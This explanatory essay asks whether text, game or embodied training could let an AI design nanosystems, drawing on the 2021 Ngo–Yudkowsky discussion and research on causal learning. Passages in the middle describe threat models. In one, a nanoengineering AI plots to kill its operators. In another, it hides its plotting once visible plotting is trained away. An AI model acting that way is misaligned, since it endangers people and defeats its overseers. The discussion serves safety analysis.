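# Text, games or bodies: what training would let an AI design nanosystems and other machines

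## The question and what it asks a machine to do

Machines with parts the size of molecules come up often in debates about advanced artificial intelligence. Engineers can describe such machines in some detail but cannot yet build the more ambitious ones, so an AI system that could design a working one would exceed human engineering ability. Suppose one system has learned from nearly everything people have written down but has never seen, moved or measured anything. A second has learned by acting, in a strategy game or through a robot's body, and being scored on the results. If asked for a working molecular machine, could either system supply one, and which kind of training would produce that ability first?

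The question goes back to a 2021 online discussion between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend). The answer affects what to expect from models that companies already train on text. If training on text is enough, more of it might eventually produce a model that can design very small machines. If engineering skill depends on acting and seeing what happens, the ability should appear first in systems that learn by acting, and a text model could explain machinery fluently but still be unable to invent machines that work.

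### Three ways of training

All of these systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, developers run it, compute the error in its output, and shift the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. They repeat this many times. The systems differ in their inputs and in where the measure of error comes from.

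A *text-only language model* is a network that learns to predict written text, with no images, sound, actions or bodily input in its training. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If a manual says "the shaft turns inside the sleeve", a network that gave "sleeve" a probability of 0.5 after the preceding words has an error of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 has an error of 4.6. Developers call this first and largest phase of training *pretraining*.

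The method avoids the cost of labeling data because the text itself supplies the right answer. For the same reason, nothing outside the text corrects its mistakes. If a handbook misprints the melting point of an alloy, a network gets a lower error by predicting the misprint than by predicting the true value. The text contains a great deal about physical things, including measurements, accident reports and simulation code, but only as somebody wrote it down.

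A *game-playing agent* learns mainly by acting in a game, as AlphaStar did in the strategy game StarCraft II. In this method, called *reinforcement learning*, the agent acts and receives a score, and training makes higher-scoring actions more likely. At each step the agent receives the state of the game, assigns probabilities to the available moves, and makes one. The game program then computes the result. In the simplest version of the method, the size of the adjustment to each move's probability depends on R − b, where R is the final score and b is the score the agent could have expected. An unexpected win makes all the moves that led to it more probable, including the bad ones, so it takes many games to separate the useful moves from the accidental ones.

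The agent makes its own data by playing, so it can try a move that appears in no human record and see what happens. The result is always correct because the rules of the game alone determine it. Those rules cover hit points and building times but not chemistry.

An *embodied agent* senses and acts through a real or simulated body. Its training data are camera images, joint angles, contact forces and motor commands. In one common method, a person steers the robot remotely, and the error is the difference between the person's commands and the network's. In another, reinforcement learning, developers give a score for a result such as a cup ending up on a shelf. Real robots are slow and break, so much of this training takes place in a *simulator*, a program that computes what an action or a design would do. The developers then move the network to the physical machine, where friction or slack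 in a gear may differ from the simulated values. Randomly varying these quantities during training makes the network less sensitive to them.

A *training environment* is whatever a system acts on and gets its score from during training. Games, simulators, code testers and laboratories can all serve as one. A system learns about what its environment contains, so a robot that stacks bricks learns about weight, contact and delay at human scale. At the scale of molecules, gravity hardly matters and heat constantly shakes every part, so experience with bricks is at best indirect preparation for designing nanosystems.

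### What a nanosystem is

A *nanosystem* is a machine whose working parts are shaped and positioned with atomic or molecular precision. The idea comes from the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. In his doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, Drexler (1991) assembled tools for designing and modelling mechanical systems with molecular precision and moving parts of nanometre size (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). He then applied them to designs for computers and manufacturing equipment. His book *Nanosystems* (1992) grew out of the same work. It begins with physics: how forces and speeds change with size, how far heat displaces a part from its intended position, how often bonds break, and how much energy motion wastes. It then covers structural components, moving parts and larger subsystems.

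A bearing, for example, holds a shaft in place while letting it turn. In the strained-shell version, the shaft is a sheet of atoms curved into a tube, and the sleeve is a wider tube around it. Strong chemical bonds hold each tube together, but no bonds join the two tubes. Atoms on the facing surfaces repel each other when they come close, which keeps the shaft centred without lubricant. The shaft turns smoothly if the atomic bumps on its surface do not line up with those on the sleeve, because the bumps then never all catch at once.

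Bending the sheet strains its bonds, and a smaller bearing strains them more because its curve is tighter. *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, a technical work on possible medical devices of this kind, puts the theoretical limit on bond strain at roughly 23% in favourable cases, for symmetrical structures of diamond-like material. According to the book, it was still unclear in 1998 how small a bearing could be before it became unstable. The book also shows a planetary gear by Drexler and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, with 3,557 atoms and twelve moving parts in a cylinder 4.3 nanometres across. They designed the gear on a computer and had no way of making it.

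Complete systems are much bigger. *Nanosystems* proposes a minimal machine for assembling diamond-like material, which would have about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms in a volume equal to a cube 100 nanometres on a side, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). The proposal tolerates about one error per hundred million manufacturing operations. If each operation placed one atom, machines of that size would average 0.2 errors, and about four in five would have none. A designer has to get the parts right and also find an assembly process that reliable.

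Proteins are hard to separate from nanosystems by definition alone. The Foresight Institute's glossary, *Some terms used in discussing nanotechnology and other anticipated technologies*, defines a molecular machine as any machine with atomically precise parts of nanometre dimensions, and allows the term for devices found in nature. The ribosome, which assembles proteins in cells, qualifies. A protein is a chain that folds into shape, largely through weak forces, and usually works in water as a somewhat flexible body. The parts in Drexler's *Nanosystems* are stiff, and strong bonds fix their shape from the start. They also differ in origin, since evolution produced nearly all known proteins. A new protein designed on a computer may well be a step towards a nanosystem, or a component of one, but designing it is a smaller task than designing a machine in which many parts have to move together.

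Drug design is further from machine design. A typical drug molecule has a few dozen atoms and works by attaching to a particular protein. Predicting how well it binds and what else it does in the body is difficult, but the designer doesn't have to make parts that turn, carry a load or fit into an assembly.

With computer chips, the difference is in how people make them. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, an updated edition of a 1986 book, Drexler (2023) uses "bulk technology" for every method that handles atoms in large numbers, from flint tools to silicon chips, and "molecular technology" for control over individual atoms and molecules. His remark that circuit parts measure micrometres is out of date, since the smallest features of current chips measure nanometres. But the contrast in method still holds, because factories pattern chips with light and etching, without choosing where each atom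 goes.

### Four parts of engineering skill

Designing a bearing like Drexler's and getting it to work would require four different abilities. A person or system can be strong in one and weak in another, so a test of one ability is weak evidence about the others.

*Knowing mechanisms* means knowing a stock of parts and principles and why they work, which is mostly what written examinations test. Someone who has this knowledge can explain that a wider ring has less strain, or that mismatched surfaces slide more easily, and can name a planetary gear as a way to trade speed for turning force.

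*Predicting what an untried design will do* takes more than recalling what is already known. For molecules, the standard procedure starts from an energy for each arrangement of the atoms. The slope of that energy gives the force on every atom. A program uses these forces to move all the atoms forward by a tiny time step, typically about a millionth of a billionth of a second, then computes the forces again. If the energies are accurate, enough steps will show whether a shaft turns in its sleeve, jams or tears the sleeve open. Experienced engineers also have a rough expectation of the result before anyone runs a program. In an AI system, an internal representation that supports such expectations, including expectations about actions the system has not seen, is called a *world model*.

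*Searching for a better design using test results* means getting from a poor bearing to a good one. Suppose the design leaves ten choices open, such as the number of atoms around the sleeve or the element that covers its surface, with ten options for each. That makes ten billion variants, far too many to simulate one by one, so the skill lies in using each failure to choose a sensible variant to try next. A program can have a good deal of this skill and almost none of the knowledge described above. For example, an optimiser can improve a bracket over thousands of simulated tests without storing any general facts about brackets.

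*Building and debugging the real object* comes after simulation. For a diamond-like bearing, it would include inventing the tools, because the parts require mechanosynthesis, which makes molecules by using a mechanical device to guide reactive molecules to chosen sites. When the first bearing fails, somebody has to find out whether the fault lies in the design, the prediction, the assembly or the instrument that detected the failure. Much of the skill this takes is *tacit knowledge*, which practitioners have but do not, or cannot, fully write down. A system that only produces a design leaves this work to people, who must still be able to make what it designs and repair it when it goes wrong.

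### How developers train current models

Few leading systems of 2026 are trained through text, games or bodies alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on language models that act, describes the usual sequence as pretraining on next-token prediction, followed by further training on specific tasks, partly from worked examples and partly by reinforcement learning. It also notes that such models now operate in language, vision and action.

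Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. The text includes prompts from reinforcement learning and preference data, which record the answers raters preferred. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists text, code, images, audio and video in pretraining, followed by reinforcement learning, and Google gives the same mixture for Gemma 4.

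Models for robots now start from the same base. Google DeepMind (2026) built Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for physical and spatial reasoning, on its general model Gemini 3.5 Flash. ER 2 takes in text, images, video and audio and outputs text, so another program has to turn its answers into movement. Training on written text contributed much to whatever such a model can do with physical objects.

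This makes it harder to answer the original question by looking at the best current systems. When a model trained on text, a billion pictures and many rounds of scored tasks produces a good design, we can't tell from the design alone which kind of training was responsible.

A few recent models are still trained almost entirely on text, and a prominent one is DeepSeek-V4, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek (2026) pretrained the larger version, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens of mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, and prioritized scientific papers and technical reports among the long documents. The company says it is still working on multimodal abilities, such as handling images.

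Prediction was only part of V4-Pro's training. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained specialist versions for areas such as coding, mathematics and tool use, first on good examples and then with reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to match the output probabilities of more than ten of these specialists. When answers are hard to check, the model itself grades the attempts against written criteria. For tool use, the company runs sandboxes, isolated computing environments in which the model issues commands and receives the results. One cluster can run hundreds of thousands of them at once.

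V4-Pro is therefore text-only in its medium, but its training still included a good deal of action. Only the base version, from before the reinforcement learning, fits the stricter definition, and perhaps not fully, because DeepSeek had already mixed "agentic data", presumably records of models working with tools, into the later part of pretraining. The company tested this base version separately. With a few worked examples in the prompt, it solved 92.6% of the school word problems in the GSM8K test and 64.5% of the harder competition problems in the MATH test.

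## The argument between Ngo and Yudkowsky

Ngo and Yudkowsky held their first two conversations in a text chat room on 5 and 8 September 2021. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, moderated, and other researchers added comments afterwards. They discussed how hard it would be to control a very capable AI system, and text, action and nanosystems came up during that discussion. Neither mentions StarCraft. The contrast between learning from text and learning by acting comes from scattered remarks, several of them about GPT-3, the text-only language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

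Yudkowsky expected that soon after anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with at least the breadth of human ability), careless developers would build a version that killed everyone. He thought the first developers would have between three months and two years to prevent this, and would need their AI to do something drastic. His usual example was building self-replicating nanosystems that melt every graphics processor, the kind of chip developers use to train AI. He said he didn't plan to do this and only meant the example to show the level of ability required. He also thought that engineering nanosystems was a less dangerous job to give an AI than solving alignment, which would require it to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

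That left open how much else an AI would have to know to design nanosystems. Ngo thought an AI could learn some of these abilities without the others, depending on its training, while Yudkowsky thought that by default it would learn them together. Yudkowsky later asked readers not to treat any of his replies as his main argument, since he had tailored them to Ngo's questions.

### What training leaves out

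Training strengthens traits that lower the error or raise the score, and traits that do neither are unlikely to appear. A system trained to answer questions about chemistry scores better if it knows chemistry, but not if it remembers what it did last month. Ngo therefore expected that systems trained mainly to predict would lack many of the traits people use to pursue goals. They might understand the world better than people do and still be much less "agentic", by which he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods.

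Ngo imagined an agent trained on scientific experiments that last hours or days. It might be very good at finding patterns in the data but lose track of what it was doing if it ran for a month, because its training had never rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky replied with an example of a skill that extended beyond its training. As he recalled, the language model Transformer-XL was trained on about 380 tokens of text at a time and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase but would have been a little surprised by a hundredfold one, while Yudkowsky wouldn't have been surprised by either.

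Ngo's evidence from existing systems was GPT-3, which could do a number of reasoning tasks although nobody had trained it to act in any environment. He said he would have been significantly less optimistic if language models had needed training in complex reinforcement-learning environments before they could reason. In that case every system that could reason would also have been trained to pursue scores through long series of actions, and it would be hard to separate the two abilities.

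People are the obvious counterexample, since they are both intelligent and ambitious. Ngo suggested that their ambition might come from their evolutionary history and not from intelligence itself. They evolved in bodies, in a harsh environment where they constantly had to work to survive, and evolution hardly selected them for science. Yudkowsky agreed with most of these facts but denied that they explained why people seek power.

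They also discussed what counts as experience. Ngo thought a video stream from a body the system is steering was very different from a file of Large Hadron Collider results, and that an AI scientist could learn from data more like the file. Yudkowsky accepted that science done purely on other people's observations would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science", and called it a real step down from building a nanomachine. But he saw no way for such a system to prevent the disaster he expected.

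### One skill under many tasks

Yudkowsky thought Ngo was separating abilities that share most of their parts. He gave the example of a system that learns to drive red cars. It will also drive blue cars without being trained on them, because almost everything it has learned applies to both. A developer who wanted a system that could drive only red cars would have to do extra work, because ordinary training would not produce one.

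Yudkowsky thought the tasks had search in common. He described solving a hard problem as looking for an input x that makes S(f(x)) high, where f is the process that turns an action or design into an outcome and S scores the outcome. In chess, x is a move and f includes the rules and the opponent's replies. For a molecular bearing, x is an arrangement of atoms and f is physics. For seizing power, x is a course of action and f includes how other people respond. These processes have little in common, but he believed that the methods for finding a good x overlap a great deal. A hard task contains many subproblems, and he expected training to find a shared method that handles all of them before it found a separate trick for each.

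Yudkowsky's evidence was human evolution. Natural selection favoured skills such as chipping flint handaxes and outwitting rivals, not proving theorems or building nuclear reactors, yet the brains that resulted could also do mathematics and nuclear engineering. He had made a similar point in 2008 to the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training for many domains. Yudkowsky said then that people have a visual cortex but no cortex for designing cars. GPT-3 later generalised across domains even more than he had predicted, and with a simpler design.

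The car comparison assumes much of what it is meant to show. Paint has nothing to do with driving, whereas molecules and people behave very differently, and a designer has to learn about each. Ngo made a general version of this objection: when we don't know how abilities work, we tend to group the ones we have always seen together. Yudkowsky granted that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would expect every mind to both see and hear. He also granted that he could not have predicted AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, at such a low level of general intelligence. AlphaFold 2 solved a hard molecular problem without being able to do much else, which is the kind of separation Ngo had in mind.

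Ngo pointed out a weakness in the evolutionary evidence, and Yudkowsky accepted it. A genome is too small to store what a person's parents knew, so each human has to learn about the world afresh, and this pressure favoured brains that could learn almost anything. A large neural network can store far more than a genome. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and funder of AI safety research, returned to the idea with Yudkowsky in a follow-up discussion. Yudkowsky said that some people would hope for a network that generalises less than a human and is therefore easier to control. He warned that its safety training would also generalise less, and might fail to carry over from easy situations to dangerous ones. Such a network would also need enormous amounts of data, and he asked where anyone would get it for nanoengineering.

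Yudkowsky contrasted shallow and deep cognition, and described GPT-3 as an interaction between huge numbers of memorised shallow patterns. He used "deep cognition" to mean problem-solving patterns that still work on new problems, including the invention of new concepts and plans. He and Ngo agreed that a rough test of shallowness is whether a system fails when given an example slightly outside its training data. A shallow system might give the product of 27 and 18 but be unable to find the area of a rectangle measuring 27 metres by 18. Yudkowsky admitted that Codex, OpenAI's model for writing programs, had already shown that those two abilities were closer together than he would have liked to say.

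Yudkowsky did not offer a definition of depth that others could measure, and he declined to name what language models lacked, in case he helped somebody to build AGI. Others doubted that there was a sharp line. In the same discussion, Tallinn said he thought Dario Amodei of Anthropic would answer that it is pattern matching at every level, and that GPT is underpowered but not missing anything fundamental. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah took a related view in a later exchange with Yudkowsky. Shah expected AI systems' rules of thumb to become gradually less shallow until they added up to real planning, and he believed that Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt change.

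### What inventing nanotechnology would take

In a later conversation, also from 2021, Ngo asked Yudkowsky to suppose that a text-only model kept improving until it could hold its own against a professor of economics. Yudkowsky asked whether the model's points would be new or ones it had read on the internet. Ngo said it might have read them, since most professors may never have made a new point either. Yudkowsky replied that the model would then be like somebody with an excellent memory who had seen the argument the day before and had a little talent for paraphrase. That talent, he said, would give it no ability to do science, make the first handaxe or design nanotechnology.

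Ngo asked which mental steps inventing nanotechnology would require. Yudkowsky's list included dropping generalisations that had guided earlier answers, finding new ways to represent a question, working out which questions to ask, and planning how to answer them. He thought that science consists of many shallow and middling steps with an occasional very deep one, and that a system unable to do any one of the necessary steps would produce no science, even if it could do most of a scientist's work.

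They tested this on engines. Ngo suggested that a car is thousands of parts that each do a particular job, and that people could build early engines without relying much on the deep principles behind them. Yudkowsky said that steam engines did not work until engineers had the mathematics of heat, and Ngo seemed to accept this. The history supports Yudkowsky less than the exchange suggests. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. The first engines came largely from trial and error, though measurement and theory greatly improved later ones.

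For nanosystems, Yudkowsky expected something like Drexler's book, corrected wherever Drexler had failed to foresee how real nanosystems would work. He thought it would contain equations or other abstract concepts that nobody has thought of yet. He said AlphaFold had neither those concepts nor the machinery to invent or use them.

Yudkowsky also had to rule out training the skill directly. Reinforcement learning can produce remarkable Go players because a computer can simulate games very quickly. He argued that simulating a billion examples of an unfamiliar engineering problem would take too much computation to be feasible. If one computer took an hour to simulate a molecular design, 10,000 computers would need more than eleven years to simulate a billion. In the follow-ups, he spoke of a trillion attempts.

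A system that cannot practise must predict the results of actions it has never tried. Yudkowsky called such a system imaginative and contrasted it with one that only repeats what worked before. He counted MuZero as imaginative, since this DeepMind program learned to predict the course of its games and used those predictions to plan. But as he understood it, MuZero hardly carried its predictions over to anything new. By his argument, neither more text nor a game-playing agent like MuZero would be enough. A nanosystem designer would need an ability to think about unfamiliar things, which he expected to extend well beyond molecules.

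Ngo found the argument fairly persuasive. Thinking about nanotechnology made him more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would bring a sharp change, but also made him expect AGI to take longer. He wasn't sure how much of the argument's appeal came from its content and how much from a vague sense that intelligence is magic. He could imagine someone training a model on research papers and adjusting it until it produced credible hypotheses about nanotechnology, but one step in that process still seemed magical to him.

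### Human help and missing samples

An AI system that cannot design a nanosystem alone might still do so with help. Ngo said in the September conversations that people could get a lot more out of less general systems by filling their gaps. He later said, more specifically, that people would find increasingly clever ways to combine narrow systems, and that if one system lacked simulated examples, people could train another to help supply them.

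Yudkowsky replied that this was circular. If real tests are expensive, accurate simulation takes an infeasible amount of computation, and there are too few samples to train the first system, then there are also too few to train a second one that generates good samples. A network trained on only a handful of real results can produce a million plausible ones for untried molecules, but most of them may repeat its mistakes.

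The reply works when the two systems need the same data, but they may not. A research group can calculate the forces in many small clusters of atoms, train a network on the results and then use it to estimate forces in larger structures with far less computation. The network can learn a good deal about the physics of many atoms from the physics of a few neighbouring ones. The approach can fail when a large machine does something that no small cluster does, and it won't supply a concept that nobody has thought of. But it shows that useful training examples can exist even when there are few examples of finished machines. People also disagree about how many experiments nanotechnology would take.

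Yudkowsky expected people to build industries in which humans did most of the work and a narrow AI did one thing well, then take the profits and not attempt anything more ambitious. This is a prediction about what businesses would choose to do as much as about what such combinations could achieve.

Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing on a test when Ngo asked how protein folding differs from designing nanotechnology that assembles itself into a computer. Yudkowsky said his view might depend on the answer. He did not believe a successor to AlphaFold could design protein factories that build nanofactories that build nanomachines. But if that task posed no new kind of mental challenge, he thought such a system could perhaps do all of it and be just as safe as AlphaFold 2.

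### A designer that does not notice people

The important safety question was what else an AI would acquire along with the ability to design nanosystems. A program that knew nothing about people might be a powerful tool with no plans of its own, while one that had goals and understood its operators could use the machines it designed against them. Yudkowsky asked how something powerful enough to invent nanotechnology would fail to notice that humans exist, or that it does.

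Ngo proposed a planner that only considers hypothetical cases. Someone gives it a situation and a goal, and it returns a plan without wanting anything to happen. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system makes sense and might be somewhat safer, but he argued that anybody could enter the real situation as the hypothetical one and get a plan for the real world. Soares raised the natural objection that describing a plan is different from carrying it out. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought the difference was small, since one added command could get the plan carried out. He also argued that having people retype a DNA sequence they didn't understand would add no safety. In his exchange with Shah, he imagined megabytes of instructions, which no human could check, directing small manipulators to place trillions of atoms.

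Ngo then asked whether training could lead a system to spend 99% of its effort on the engineering and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky thought that a system designing nanosystems would be lethal even if it spent only 1% of its time on how to kill its operators. To be safe, it would have to think about killing them so little that it never completed the thought.

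Yudkowsky considered whether an AI could build nanotechnology the way a beaver builds dams, with specialised abilities and no general understanding of engineering. He answered, "Perhaps, but not by default". He said that among the more plausible strokes of luck one could name in advance was that training might combine shallow patterns into a nanoengineer that never learned enough to understand the wider world and the people in it. He doubted this partly because no animal has evolved to smelt iron, even though iron claws would be useful.

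Ngo proposed instead comparing how much a nanoengineering system's reward would rise if it started to model people with how much it would rise if it got better at nanoengineering. If the second gain were much larger, training should mostly produce engineering skill. Yudkowsky answered that humans had not acquired nuclear power by being rewarded for nuclear power plants. Ngo thought this was true only because humans have a small genome and must learn everything again in each generation, and they did not pursue the point further.

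The kind of training bears on this question, and not entirely in Ngo's favour. In the follow-ups, Yudkowsky considered how to build a superhuman engineer that was worse than a chimpanzee at modelling other minds. It would help if the system never had to predict agents who were thinking about other agents. A system trained to predict large amounts of human writing does have to, because people wrote much of it while thinking about other people. Predicting human games of Go could have a similar effect, since players choose moves based on what they think their opponent intends. A system that only plays Go to win against copies of itself has less need to learn about people.

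So a language model trained only on text might lack goals, as Ngo hoped, but it would still know about people. An agent trained on games could be ignorant of people, though it would have practice at pursuing goals. Yudkowsky did not think that ignorance would keep anyone safe. By default, he said, an AI engineer that knew nothing about people would plot against its operators openly, and they would train away the visible plotting and assume they had solved the problem.

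### How the expectations have fared

Ngo wanted advance predictions because they would help him tell a precise concept from an evocative metaphor. He explained this in a comment that Rob Bensinger, who helped prepare the conversations for publication, quoted in the later discussion between Shah and Yudkowsky. Ngo and Yudkowsky made few advance predictions, and Yudkowsky said his model of intelligence ruled out very little. But some of their remarks are definite enough to compare with later events.

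Ngo predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly", and he expected it to require new techniques. Yudkowsky also sensed that mathematics is shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go, and he noted that computers had mastered Go but not mathematics. He would have been astonished to learn that keeping up with the far reaches of human mathematics was harder than developing nanotechnology.

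Nothing has overturned that order, since nobody can yet build the more ambitious nanosystems. Ngo's claim about shallowness is harder to settle, even with high scores in mathematics. By the rough test from 2021, a shallow system fails just outside its training data, so a model that solved a really new problem would seem to pass. But without a measure of depth, we could not tell whether the model was no longer shallow or whether a great deal of shallow thinking goes further than Yudkowsky believed.

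Yudkowsky was pretty sure that GPT-4 would not produce reasonable science papers that were actually correct. For a GPT-5 with the same architecture as GPT-3, but more layers and more training, his answer was still "largely 'nope'". He could not absolutely rule out that people could find some way to use shallow systems to produce such papers within five years, but it would have surprised him.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but it was not the model he had described. By then OpenAI was also using reinforcement learning to train its models to reason at length before answering, so his forecast about a larger GPT-3 was never properly tested. The five years run out at the end of 2026. Papers in mathematics would be weaker evidence against him, because he had already set mathematics apart as the shallower field.

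Ngo and Yudkowsky would also find it hard to agree on what counts as a real science paper. Yudkowsky thought that many published papers only rearrange scientific sentences, so a favourable review would prove little to him. He first recalled that people had written the successful hoax papers by hand, but then found a 2015 news report about three MIT students whose machine-generated papers had fooled journals. Ngo said that Yudkowsky's distrust of reviewers made it harder to find a test on which their predictions would differ.

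Ngo had also suggested a practical experiment. People in the bottom tenth for intelligence would study an economics textbook for a month, then compete with GPT-3 at answering questions about inflation and prices. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned its answers from textbooks. He said that for a fair comparison, people would have to read a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation, write their own and be told whether they sounded real. He thought the result, whoever won, would have no more to do with scientific talent than a calculator's perfect arithmetic does.

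The change in training also makes Ngo's expectations hard to judge. He had predicted that systems trained only to answer questions would lack the traits of an agent. Developers now reward models for using tools and completing long tasks, and some have built game-playing agents on top of language models. A current model that pursues a goal for hours doesn't refute him, because developers trained it to do so. But the change removes much of the reassurance he took from GPT-3, because that reassurance depended on developers continuing to train systems as they had trained GPT-3.

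Yudkowsky suspected that adding layers to GPT-3 would not be enough for AGI, and developers did add something else. He deserves little credit for this, since he never said what else was needed. He did mention that MuZero could search more deeply when given more computation, while GPT-3 could not. Models that write out long chains of reasoning can now use extra computation in a comparable way, although they were first trained to predict text.

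Ngo's optimism depended on reasoning appearing in language models before developers trained them in complex environments. This condition is easier to check, and it was met. GPT-3 was already an example when he spoke. It is less clear whether the harder reasoning of current models could have appeared in the same way, since most of them have been trained both on text and in complex environments.

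## What can be learned from records and what needs action

Yudkowsky thought that doing science purely on other people's observations would be a real step down from building a nanomachine. The size of that step depends on what the observations record. A language model can train on a factory's production log or an engineer's report of an experiment, but the report can settle a question that no quantity of logs would.

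### The furnace and the additive

Suppose a factory makes 100 metal parts in a good furnace and 100 in a poor one. Parts from the good furnace turn out strong 90% of the time, and parts from the poor furnace 30%. Out of habit, the workers mix an additive that has no effect into 80 of the good furnace's parts but only 20 of the poor furnace's.

| | Good furnace | Poor furnace | All parts |
|---|---|---|---|
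| With additive | 72 of 80 strong | 6 of 20 strong | 78 of 100 strong |
| Without additive | 18 of 20 strong | 24 of 80 strong | 42 of 100 strong |

In the log, 78% of the parts with the additive are strong, compared with 42% of those without it. The whole difference comes from the furnaces, because most of the parts with the additive came from the good one. If the log lists only the additive and the strength of each part, a reader would wrongly conclude that the additive nearly doubles the share of strong parts.

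To find out what the additive does, somebody has to choose which parts get it by a method unrelated to the furnace, such as tossing a coin. On average, half the parts with the additive then come from each furnace, and 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% of them are strong. The same calculation gives 60% for the parts without it. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the log gives P(strong | additive) = 0.78, while the test gives P(strong | do(additive)) = 0.60. The "do" means somebody set the value rather than only observing it.

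A longer log would not help, because it would still show 78% and 42% after a million parts. A factory with a single furnace and an additive that worked could produce the same two figures, so a reader can't tell from them which factory they came from. If the log also recorded the furnace, the reader could compare parts made with and without the additive in the same furnace, and would see no difference. But somebody must have thought to record the furnace, and the reader has to be sure that nothing else influenced the workers' choice.

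Suppose an engineer runs the coin-toss test and writes that 60% of the parts were strong with the additive and 60% without. The engineer had to run the test to find out that the additive doesn't help, but anyone else can learn this by reading the result.

A language model learns to predict both production logs and reports of the test. Its error is lowest if it predicts 78% in a log and 60% in a report. If someone asks whether to buy the additive, the model also has to treat the report as the better guide. It may have learned to do so from the many texts that explain why a randomised test is more reliable than a log. But a single report among thousands of logs may have little effect on its parameters.

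### Whether text can teach what it is about

All of this assumes that a reader can understand the report. In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on text cannot. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, its *form*, and define *meaning* as the relation between a form and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate by it. To understand e is to recover i. A language model's training data contain expressions but not intents, so they concluded that the model cannot learn how expressions relate to intents.

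Bender and Koller illustrated this with a story about two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies from statistical patterns. Then it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk well enough. But when the other person sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus, which has never seen rope or a coconut, can only send back general praise. When a bear attacks and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a text-only model from 2019, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

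Bender and Koller also imagined a model trained on all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, without any record of what the programs do when they run. The model would fail if asked to execute a program, because its data never linked code to results. They reported colleagues' objection that GitHub also contains unit tests, short pieces of code that state what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could get some of the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

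That concession applies to much more than Java. People have written down the results of many experiments, and a sentence reporting that a rope snapped under a certain load links an action to its outcome much as a unit test does. The developer may not have to point out such passages. If a test states that the factorial of 5 is 120, a network that has learned what the factorial function does will give "120" a higher probability than one that hasn't, so ordinary training on prediction favours learning it. The octopus heard only two people chatting. If the cable had carried an engineering library, the octopus might have been able to tell which rope would hold, though it still couldn't have picked out a coconut on a beach.

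Being able to identify the object a word refers to, such as a coconut, matters less for molecular design than it does on an island. A designer of a molecular bearing specifies elements and coordinates, and a simulator or instrument connects those symbols to physics. Human chemists have never seen a carbon atom the way they have seen a coconut. They know it through measurements and equations, most of which are in print.

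Bender and Koller's claim is also hard to test by performance. They noted that some programs learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, with nothing to link them. If these became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their argument, or it would mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If a text-only model designed a nanosystem that worked, someone could likewise deny that the model had understood its own design. For engineering, measuring how much such models know about physical things is more useful than deciding whether that knowledge counts as meaning.

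### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Reading about the furnace test teaches a fact about one additive. An inventor also has to find out things that nobody has tested. Pearl argued that a system which only fits recorded data can never reason about actions and experiments, whatever it is trained to optimise. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asking whether an agent could learn to carry out successful new experiments by reading about past ones.

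In their simplest setting, each episode has five variables, A to E, connected by a new random network of causes. The agent has five steps to set variables and watch how the others respond. Then a cue indicates one variable, and the agent has to make its value as high as possible. The agent learned by predicting the actions in records of an expert program, and never acted during training. The expert program set each variable in turn, worked out the causes, and then made the best choice. This training is close to how a language model learns to predict text.

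In all the training records, D had no effect on E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated because of a shared cause. The researchers then let the agent act in networks where D was the strongest influence on E. The agent discovered this link through its own experiments and used it, whereas an agent that had only memorised which variables matter would have left D alone. Its scores came close to the best possible, and its choices matched the expert's much more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating whatever had given the highest value earlier. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five relevant ones. The agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, including in combinations that no record contained.

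The agent succeeded because it had learned a procedure for finding causes that still works when the causes are new. It also needed to act during testing, though not during training. In follow-up experiments, only watching the variables during testing was not enough. A text-only model is in a similar position if it is connected to a simulator or a laboratory after training.

The procedure was harder to learn in a world of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. One of these features determined which object earned a reward, and the agent could find out which by altering objects and picking them up. Agents learned much better if their training also required them to predict written explanations of each result, for instance that shape was what mattered. In a related test, the rewarded object in the training records always stood out in all three features, so the records alone could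 not show which one mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and the same held for colour and texture. The training was like having records in which every part with the additive came from the good furnace, but someone had noted that the furnace was responsible.

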